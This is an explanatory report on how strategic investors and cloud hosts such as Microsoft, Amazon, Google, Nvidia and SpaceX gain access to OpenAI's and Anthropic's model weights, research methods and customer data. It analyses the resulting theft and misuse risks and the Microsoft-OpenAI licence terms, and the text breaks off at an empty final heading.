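# Strategic investors' access to AI model weights and research as a security risk

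## AI companies' secrets and the investors who finance them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of large AI models, get much of their money from a handful of bigger technology companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own stakes in one or both of them and also rent out the data centres where the models are trained and run. Nvidia owns stakes in both and makes chips for those data centres. A strategic investor is a company that buys a stake partly for business reasons, such as selling computing power or chips, and not only for the financial return. Strategic investors are usually also suppliers, and often competitors, so they can have much more access to the developer's technology than ordinary shareholders do. The security question is whether this access makes the technology more likely to be stolen or to reach people the developer never meant to have it.

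### What a developer has to protect

An AI model's weights are a very long list of numbers that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer starts with random values, feeds the model a huge collection of text, images and other material (the training data), and runs a program (the training code) that adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Further training turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions but refuses some of them. The final weights are the product of months of computing. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable hardware and the code to run the model can use it without the developer, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses.

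Model weights are expensive to produce, but the files are small. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit office connection could transfer it in about four and a half hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A stolen copy loses commercial value quickly, because it stays the same while the developer moves on to the next model. Its usefulness for doing harm fades more slowly. A model that can help plan a cyberattack this year can still do so next year, although defenders may have better tools by then.

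Training data is bulkier than model weights. Fifteen trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), at roughly four bytes each, come to 60 terabytes, and video adds far more. A rival can collect much of the raw material from the public web. The parts worth stealing are smaller: the filtered selection, the examples that developers pay experts to write, the practice tasks with checkable answers, and the records of users' conversations, which also raise privacy concerns. Developers can use good data to train several generations of models. The training code takes up the least disk space, but the developer's engineers write it for their own machines and tools and keep rewriting it, so a thief would have to do a lot of work to run it elsewhere.

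A developer's secrets also include its unpublished research methods, such as which mixtures of data work, which training technique gave an unexpected gain, and which expensive experiments failed. Some of this knowledge is written in documents, but an engineer can also explain some of it in conversation, which monitoring of file transfers will not catch. A method keeps its value until competitors discover it or somebody publishes it, which may take weeks or years. To profit from it, the recipient needs skilled staff and a great many chips, which a large cloud company has and a criminal gang does not.

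OpenAI's revised agreement with Microsoft treats research methods and model weights separately. OpenAI's announcement of the agreement (2025) defines "research IP" as the confidential methods used in developing models and systems, and excludes model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft's rights to research IP and to the excluded items end at different times.

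### Why developers took money from their suppliers

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, cost a great deal before they earn anything. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reported from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Serving its existing customers cost only $2.4 billion.

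A venture fund can supply cash, but a developer also needs chips and customers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced a $110 billion funding round, lists the company's needs as compute, distribution and capital. Cloud companies can offer all three. At the start of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not sell the AI chips they designed for themselves, so a developer could use them only by renting time in the designer's own cloud, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency. The staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain the confidential partnership agreements. Cloud companies also run online marketplaces where their business customers buy AI services. From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue this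 way, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

The investor also gets a very large customer. Amazon told shareholders in its first-quarter 2026 results that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts' worth of its Trainium chips and that Anthropic would secure up to five. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

When a cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, much of the money comes back to it as revenue, because their agreement obliges the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the company's cloud. The investor also keeps the shares. FTC staff called this circular spending and suggested that it is one way for cloud companies to reduce what they would lose if the developer failed. The investor still has to pay for the chips and electricity, so the shares are not free.

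By 2026 AI companies had committed to spend far more with their investors than those investors had put in. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about six times Amazon's investment, so most of the money has to come from customers and other investors. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), citing the amended filing, reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments across all its suppliers by early November 2026.

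Some newer arrangements involve no cash. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent. The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the balance it owes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found these terms in contracts attached to Anthropic's IPO filing, along with a provision that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. The prices and revenue targets are blacked out.

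The loop matters for security because the computing happens in the investor's data centres. A model runs only on machines that hold its weights, so a developer that spends an investor's money there puts a copy of its most valuable asset on the investor's hardware. A developer with several such backers has copies in several companies' data centres.

### Who owns what

Microsoft was OpenAI's first big backer, from 2019. In October 2025 it held about 27% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at $135 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI raised money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group that had already invested about $34.6 billion. The round added $110 billion of new shares to a $730 billion valuation, which would have cut Microsoft's stake to about 23% if it bought none of them. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at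 $1.25T valuation*, OpenAI raised a further $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would reduce each existing stake by less than a hundredth.

SoftBank Group said in *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) that investing another $30 billion would bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. It paid the $30 billion in three instalments, the last on 1 October, according to a report on its November results by the Chinese business news site 每经网, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

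Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Alongside the public sale, it sold $26.0 billion of stock privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon's stake comes largely from loans it made in 2023 and 2024. The loans can be converted into shares at a few dollars each, compared with the offer price of $83, and Amazon has converted only some of them.

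| Developer | Investor | Amount and date | Share of the company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $13.75bn, 2019 to October 2024 | About 27% in October 2025, before the 2026 rounds | FTC; OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50bn, announced 27 February 2026 | About 6% at that round's valuation | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $30bn, announced 27 February 2026 | Just under 4% at that round's valuation | OpenAI |
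| OpenAI | SoftBank | $64.6bn in total, last payment 1 October 2026 | About 13% | SoftBank Group; 每经网 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | $18bn in total by October 2026 | 14.7%; 23.8% if it converts all its loans | EconoTimes; Technopolis News |
| Anthropic | Google | $10bn in November 2026, on top of earlier investments | 13.7% | EconoTimes; Technopolis News |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | $10bn in November 2026 | Not stated | Technopolis News |
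| Anthropic | Microsoft | Less than $6bn in November 2026 | Not stated | Anthropic; Technopolis News |

The percentages for Amazon and Google in Anthropic are projections from just before the listing. Anthropic then sold more shares to the public than it had planned, so the true percentages are probably a little lower. The amounts for Amazon and Nvidia in OpenAI are those OpenAI announced, and the two companies may not have paid them in full yet. The entries for Nvidia and Microsoft in Anthropic cover only the November purchase and leave out earlier stakes. Foreign government-backed funds also invest in AI developers, and national-security law is relevant to those investments.

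Strategic investors have less formal power than the size of their stakes suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its Class N shares, the class it sold privately in November, as primarily strategic business partners. These shares earn the same returns as ordinary shares but generally carry no vote. No class of shares entitles its owner to examine a model. These investors get any technical access through the agreements they sign when they buy the shares, and by operating the computers that run the models.

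Most of the investors in the table also build their own models. Google's Gemini competes directly with the products of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon train models too. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by EconoTimes, says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, mostly to sell chips. SoftBank is the least direct rival, though a subsidiary trains Japanese-language models. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each does business with two competitors that have a strong interest in learning about each other's work.

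### What could go wrong

People who worry about investors' access often have different harms in mind, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

An investor might misuse what it learns from a developer. For example, a cloud company's engineer could learn that a certain technique works while helping a developer with its training runs, and the cloud company's own model team could try it the next month. Unpublished methods are the asset most at risk from such misuse, because the investor has the staff and chips to use them. FTC staff warned that the agreements may let cloud companies use what they learn from their partners to develop competing products. The staff reported no case of this happening and said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. The developer bears the direct loss, but the public also has some stake if a powerful technique ends up with a less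 careful company.

Secrets can also be stolen from an investor that has done nothing wrong. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a bribed employee could get into the investor's systems and take what the developer has stored there. Weights are the obvious target because a thief needs only hardware to run them. But a developer without its own data centres has to keep its weights on another company's machines, whether or not that company is an investor. A cloud company's stake therefore adds little to the risk if the company would have hosted the model anyway, but it adds more if the stake is why the developer uses that host, or uses three hosts where one would do. An experienced cloud company may also guard its machines better than a young developer could.

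The technology can also spread without anyone breaking a rule. A licence may allow an investor to build on a model, put it into its own products, run it in more places and let more people work on it. Microsoft, for example, has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032. Licensed uses like these create more copies and give more people access, under the control of a company that did not train the model and may judge its dangers differently. Encryption and background checks do not prevent this, because the people using the technology are entitled to it. The limits have to be in the agreement from the start, but a developer that needs several billion dollars of computing cannot always insist on them.

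## Kinds of access an investor can have

An investor's "access" to a developer's technology can mean a customer account, a board seat or physical access to the building where the weights are stored. Each exposes something different to the investor and to anyone who breaks into the investor's systems. Six kinds of access cover most arrangements between AI developers and their investors, and a large cloud company often has several.

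### From customer account to board seat

Use through an interface means sending requests to a model and getting answers back, without access to the weights. Any paying customer can do this. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products. A dishonest user could collect millions of answers and train another model on them (distillation), which gives the new model similar abilities without the original's weights. A thief who broke into the user's systems would get its passwords for the service and any questions and answers it had stored. The developer can cancel the passwords once it learns of the theft.

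Custody is physical or administrative control of the machines that hold or process the weights. A host's staff run the building, replace broken parts and maintain the software underneath the customer's programs. A dishonest host could look for the finished weights on machines that serve customers, and on machines used for training it could also look for the training data, training code and unfinished versions of the next model. A thief who got far enough into the host's systems could take the same things. How far the thief would have to get depends on how the host has built those systems and on what the developer encrypts.

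A licence is a legal right to use, modify or build on a model or method. A dishonest licensee can use the model in ways the licence forbids, such as to help train a competing model. A licence adds to the risk of theft only if the developer hands over material under it, such as source code, documentation or a copy of the weights.

Technical knowledge is an understanding of how the developer builds its models. FTC staff found that the partnership agreements may let the companies place engineers inside each other's organisations, and that the agreements include plans to design chips around the developers' models. A dishonest partner could use a developer's method in its own models. The developer would struggle to prove this, because both companies' researchers read the same published work and could have had the same idea independently. A thief could take documents and messages, but would have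 to hire or bribe an engineer to learn anything nobody had written down.

Data includes customers' conversations with the model, the volume of their requests, and the developer's prices and revenue. Cloud marketplaces bill Anthropic's customers and pass on the money after taking a fee, according to EconoTimes. Their operators therefore know who is buying and how much. Anthropic's prospectus says that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate." A dishonest operator could undercut those prices or approach the biggest customers with its own model. A thief might prefer the conversations, which can contain customers' secrets. A thief could also use sales figures to trade a listed company's shares before it publishes its results.

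Investors can gain influence through votes, board seats and rights to be consulted. Directors receive confidential papers, which a thief could read by breaking into a director's email. A dishonest investor could also use its influence to get other kinds of access, such as by pressing the developer to choose its cloud or agree to a wider licence. FTC staff noted that the partnerships leave open the possibility of the cloud company buying the developer, which would give it access to all of the developer's weights and research.

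Of the six kinds of access, only custody is enough by itself to let an investor get at the weights. A licence does so only if the developer delivers a copy, and influence does so only if the developer yields to the investor's pressure.

### Legal right and practical ability

A host may store a customer's weights but have no right to run them for itself. Copying them would break the contract and, in the United States, would probably be theft of trade secrets. Conversely, a company may have a licence to a model that runs only on someone else's machines, which it cannot use until the developer supplies a copy or a connection. If the developer refuses, the company can sue, but the case may outlast the model's commercial life.

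Amazon has an intermediate level of access to Claude, Anthropic's model. It runs and sells Claude through Bedrock, its service for running AI models from several companies, but *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (張, 2026) reports that Amazon's engineers cannot customise Anthropic's models in any depth. That limit could come from a contract or from the way Anthropic packages the model. The difference matters for security because a technical barrier might stop a thief inside Amazon's systems, but a contract would not.

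Legal limits work best on companies that expect to be caught if they break them and have a lot to lose. They do little to stop a bribed technician or a foreign intelligence service. The terms of a licence are therefore more useful for predicting how an investor will use a developer's technology than for predicting what a thief could take from the investor. Judging the risk of theft requires knowing who can access the machines and what they could copy.

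A contract can end the right to use model weights and research on a fixed date, but the licensee's ability to use them can last longer. It may still have backup copies it forgot to delete, and its engineers will remember the methods they learned.

### Amazon and Google as shareholders without votes

Anthropic's Class N stock gives investors ownership without voting rights. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to the final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N. If Amazon sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to ordinary Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

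Voting rights would not have given Amazon much control. Anthropic's founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so an investor with 14.6% of the shares could not outvote them even if all its shares carried votes. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the directors.

Class N therefore restricts influence, which was already weak, and does not change the other five kinds of access. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the cloud companies may gain insight into its operations that could help their competing efforts. It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate." Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study of these partnerships as its chair, said in November 2026 that the companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

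An investor can also have influence without voting rights. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about an Anthropic model before a crackdown by the Trump administration, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Officials and developers have reason to listen to the head of a company that hosts and sells a model.

### SpaceX as a host without shares

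In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had become a competitor by buying xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Anthropic urgently needed computing power. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, its chief executive said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX could spare the data centre because it had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

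SpaceX is not among Anthropic's strategic investors, but it has custody of machines that Anthropic uses. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the capacity as a dedicated block for both training and inference (running finished models for users). The machines could therefore hold training data and unfinished models as well as finished weights, depending on what Anthropic runs there. A dedicated block means Anthropic does not share the machines with other customers, but SpaceX still controls the site. Even without reading any files, a site operator can measure electricity use and network traffic, and may be able to tell from them when a large training run starts.

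The two companies' operations soon moved closer together. When they announced the deal, xAI was to stay on a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2. By June the agreement also covered capacity at Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 chips across both sites, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

SpaceX has bargaining power over Anthropic without owning any of it. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX under agreements that run into 2029. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX told the US stock-market regulator that it could easily give the computing capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

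But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic for revenue. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, 2026). If Anthropic caught SpaceX copying its weights, SpaceX could lose more than a billion dollars a month. That is a strong reason not to try, provided that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic seems to consider the arrangement safe enough to extend, since Musk said in November that it wanted another ten gigawatts of capacity (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026).

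A developer's shareholder list is therefore a poor guide to who holds its weights. Even the supplier list in its prospectus can be incomplete. In *Adding it Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company that its prospectus does not name.

### Investors who bring only money

Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that led a funding round in Anthropic in 2025, does not sell cloud services or chips. Investors of this type usually get regular financial reports while the AI company is private, and sometimes a board seat. They may also see forecasts and hear about unreleased models. They have no custody of any machines and do not need a licence.

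A dishonest fund could pass a developer's plans to a competitor in which it also owns shares. A thief who broke into the fund could take financial forecasts, board papers and perhaps some description of the next model. Losing this material could embarrass the developer and harm its business, but nobody could use it to run Claude. The financial information also loses some of its value once the developer lists on a stock exchange and has to publish its results every quarter.

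### What remains without the shares

Suppose Amazon sold all its shares in Anthropic, gave up its convertible loans and cancelled its promises to invest more, but every commercial agreement between the two companies stayed in force.

| Kind of access | Where Amazon gets it | After Amazon gives up its investment |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Buying Claude for its own use and products | Unchanged |
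| Custody | Hosting agreement, to April 2036 | Unchanged |
| Licence | Agreement to sell Claude through its cloud | Unchanged |
| Technical knowledge | Running Anthropic's workloads and working with it on chips | Mostly unchanged, though Anthropic might share less about future plans |
| Data | Billing customers and measuring usage | Unchanged, except for anything Anthropic tells investors privately |
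| Influence | Being a major supplier and a source of future funding | Weaker without the funding, but Amazon is still a major supplier |

If Amazon gave up its investment, it would still hold almost everything a thief would want from it. The investment has more effect on how Amazon came to be a host, how much it hosts and for how long.

Zinner found that Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion of further financing, available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements. This gives Anthropic a reason to run more of its work on Amazon's machines than it would if it chose on price and security alone. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, partly subject to conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies.

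The agreements with investors are also much harder to leave. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon $110 billion, Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033 and Google about $121.3 billion by July 2033, whether or not it uses the machines. It can end one of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. If Anthropic lost confidence in SpaceX's security in 2028, it could leave that contract in three months. With Amazon, it could move its weights elsewhere but would still owe an average of $11 billion a year unless the security failure counted as a serious breach.

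Share ownership may not have caused these long terms. A cloud company that builds data centres for one customer wants a long commitment whether or not it owns part of that customer, and SpaceX says it chose its own short term. Four suppliers are too few to separate the effect of investment from those of size, price and custom-made chips.

Investment gives a cloud company the most bargaining power when the developer is short of cash. Anthropic no longer is. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it was having trouble buying enough computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor, 張 reported. A company that controls scarce chips can demand favourable terms without owning shares in the developer. Investment probably matters more when a younger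 developer needs both cash and chips.

Owning shares also gives a host a reason to guard the developer's secrets. At the offer price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion, so a leak that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion. Without the shares, Amazon would still have a contract and a reputation to protect, but it would have less to lose if a competitor obtained Claude's weights. This incentive applies to Amazon's management but hardly to a technician bribed to copy the weights, who would lose almost nothing if Anthropic's share price fell.

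## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and research

Microsoft has far broader rights to OpenAI's technology than Amazon is known to have to Claude, and no other publicly known investor licence is as broad. Microsoft's licence covers the models OpenAI sells, and it has also covered models OpenAI keeps for its own use and the confidential methods behind both. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten the terms several times since 2019. They publish only summaries of the newer terms, so outsiders disagree about what some of them mean.

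### The early terms and the AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. Much of what the public knows about the early contracts comes from exhibits in that case, in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, DW reported, so its verdict did not interpret the licence.

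OpenAI announced in 2019 that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The 2019 contract, which later became a trial exhibit, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI. After such a declaration, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

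People could argue for years about whether a system outperforms humans at most valuable work. The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly also required AGI to be capable of earning OpenAI's early investors about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* attributes this to a report by The Information. Microsoft was by far the largest of those investors. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, GeekWire reported from the trial. The financial requirement therefore protected Microsoft's access to new models until OpenAI could pay it most of the return it hoped for.

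In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but it did not disclose this until January 2023, when it announced a further $10 billion. Microsoft (2025) said its rights covered OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its AI assistant, Copilot. Those rights ran through 2030. But according to TechRepublic, the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

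### Nadella's claim that Microsoft could continue alone

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and many employees threatened to resign. Within days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a magazine interview that Microsoft could continue the work alone even if OpenAI disappeared. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he said, adding that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them." The American Bazaar reported that when Musk's lawyers asked him about this in 2026, Nadella testified that he had wanted to assure customers they could count on Microsoft.

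Microsoft's licence would have let it keep selling the existing models without OpenAI's staff, but that weekend it evidently thought it needed OpenAI's researchers to build the next ones. It set up a new subsidiary and offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. It estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, about twice what it had invested in the company. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been for those people to join a competitor.

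His claim also had a legal weakness, because Microsoft was not allowed to use OpenAI's research to develop AGI and so could not simply take over a laboratory whose purpose was to do so. Microsoft probably had the right to run and adapt what OpenAI had already made, but whether it could have trained a successor would have depended on where ordinary model development ended and the pursuit of AGI began.

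Nadella had worried about this dependence before the crisis. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared its largest investment, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with most of the profit. Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for its own researchers and one for OpenAI, and so was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development." In exchange, Microsoft wanted access to the results, among other things.

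### The October 2025 agreement

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board, but OpenAI needed its approval because the 2019 deal let Microsoft block major changes to the company's structure. A financing round led by SoftBank also depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year. This put Microsoft in a strong position to ask for a longer licence, which it received.

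Microsoft's rights to models and products now run through 2032, two years longer than before. They include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." The announcement does not specify the guardrails or who judges whether they are adequate. OpenAI can no longer trigger the AGI terms by itself, because an independent expert panel must verify any declaration that it has reached AGI. The companies did not name the panel's members or explain how they would choose them.

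Microsoft's rights to research IP, which includes OpenAI's confidential development methods, end earlier, either when the panel verifies AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI also counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP. These may be the most valuable research IP, because an unreleased model can be more capable than anything on sale.

Microsoft also "retains" its rights to items outside research IP, including weights, architecture (the design of the network), fine-tuning code (for training a finished model further) and data-centre technology. OpenAI gave no end date for these rights.

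Readers have interpreted the missing date differently. Lockwood, in notes on the announcement, asked whether Microsoft has rights to both categories on different terms. A news report, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, states that Microsoft's rights to weights and code end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030. Microsoft would then have two years or more in which it could use OpenAI's models but had no right to their weights, which is possible if OpenAI runs the models itself. But OpenAI attached the earlier date only to research IP, and weights are the main component of a model. Microsoft's rights to the weights of released models therefore probably last through 2032.

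Microsoft can now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. "Compute thresholds" have replaced the ban on using OpenAI's research to build AGI. They limit the amount of computing used for Microsoft's models if it pursues AGI with OpenAI's IP before anyone declares AGI. OpenAI said the thresholds were significantly above the size of the systems used to train leading models in October 2025, but gave no figure.

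The faster training runs grow, the sooner such a limit would matter. Suppose the threshold were ten times the largest run of October 2025 and the largest runs tripled in size every year. Microsoft could then match the biggest models in the industry until about the end of 2027. With a threshold of a hundred times, it could do so until the end of 2029. The companies have not said whether Microsoft may exceed the threshold with OpenAI's permission, or how OpenAI would check a claim that a model was built without its IP.

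The agreement also changed who else could have access to OpenAI's technology. It let OpenAI release some models with open weights, which anyone can download. It also ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and six days after the agreement closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion infrastructure deal with Amazon.

### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft's licence remained exclusive for only six more months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) that the licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI can therefore offer similar rights to other companies, including Microsoft's competitors.

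OpenAI also became free to serve all its products from any cloud. Two months earlier, in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) had confirmed that Azure was the only cloud for its "stateless" interfaces, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones. This included requests that came through OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. While the rule lasted, it kept the models behind those interfaces on Microsoft's machines. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that in practice OpenAI was already working with other clouds: Google had been running some of OpenAI's services since 2025, and Microsoft had hinted that it might challenge the Amazon deal but never sued.

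OpenAI's April announcement did not mention research IP, the expert panel or the compute thresholds, but it did change the payment terms. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft a share of its revenue only until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI will now make these payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a cap that The Information put at $38 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) concluded from the new wording that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Foley read it the same way.

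They are right about the payments, but the wording does not show that AGI no longer matters for research. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, so the October research terms probably still apply. But the companies said they wanted to simplify the agreement, and it would be odd to keep an expert panel for a single purpose. The companies may have dropped the panel and let the research rights run to a fixed date, or replaced those rights with something else. The contract would settle the question, but the announcement does not include it.

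If the research terms survive, OpenAI has less to gain from declaring AGI than it had in October 2025. At that time, a verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its research rights and the revenue payments. The exclusivity has since ended and the payments no longer depend on AGI, so the main remaining benefit would be cutting off Microsoft's access to research. A declaration would also end the compute thresholds, which might disadvantage OpenAI.

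### How the terms apply to a model and a method

The table shows how the October 2025 terms, as amended in April 2026, would apply to three things OpenAI might have, assuming the research terms are still in force.

| OpenAI's asset | What Microsoft may have | Until when | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model | Use in its own products, with rights to the weights, architecture, and code for running and fine-tuning the model | Probably through 2032 | Whether OpenAI has to deliver the files, and whether Microsoft may train its own models on the outputs |
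| A model for internal use only | Rights to it as research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Whether these rights include the weights, and when a model stops being internal |
| A confidential training method | Rights to the method | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Whether OpenAI has to explain it, and whether Microsoft has to stop using it afterwards |

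Suppose OpenAI develops a new training method in early 2027 and uses it to build a model for its own researchers. Both are research IP, so Microsoft has rights to both. If OpenAI decides in 2028 to sell the model, Microsoft's rights to the model will run through 2032, but its rights to the method will still end in 2030 at the latest.

Now suppose the panel verifies AGI in the middle of 2027. Microsoft immediately loses its rights to the method and to the internal model. When OpenAI releases the model in 2028, Microsoft regains its rights to the model but not to the method, because the licence covers models made after AGI. If OpenAI never releases the model, Microsoft regains neither. After AGI, OpenAI could therefore keep its most capable models from Microsoft by using them only internally.

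OpenAI might find it harder to keep the method secret, because an engineer who reads fine-tuning code can often work out the training method it carries out. Microsoft could still have a right to the code in 2031, a year after losing its right to the method. Neither announcement covers this overlap or mentions returning or deleting anything when a right ends.

A finished model that OpenAI plans to sell but has not launched is not yet a product, and it may not be research IP either, because it is not intended only for internal use. Developers often test models for weeks or months before launch, and during that time a thief or competitor would particularly want a copy.

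### Disputes over o1 and Windsurf

Microsoft's right to OpenAI's methods did not guarantee that OpenAI would explain them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The Information reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, complained on a video call that autumn that OpenAI was not providing documentation of how o1 did this. Microsoft could offer o1 to its Azure customers, but it apparently lacked the knowledge to build a similar model. OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay sharing that knowledge, because Suleyman's division was training its own models.

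The second dispute concerned technology that OpenAI did not yet own. In 2025 it planned to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion. Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's intellectual property and would apparently have extended to Windsurf's after the purchase. Microsoft sells a competing tool, GitHub Copilot, and The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have Windsurf's technology. The purchase fell through the next month, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology. OpenAI's summary of the October agreement excludes its consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights but does not mention companies that OpenAI buys, so the same disagreement could happen again.

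Both accounts come from unnamed people, and neither company has published its version. The accounts fit what one would expect from the contract. OpenAI promised Microsoft broad access to its work when OpenAI badly needed money, and became less willing to provide that access as Microsoft became a competitor.

### Evidence that Microsoft has copies

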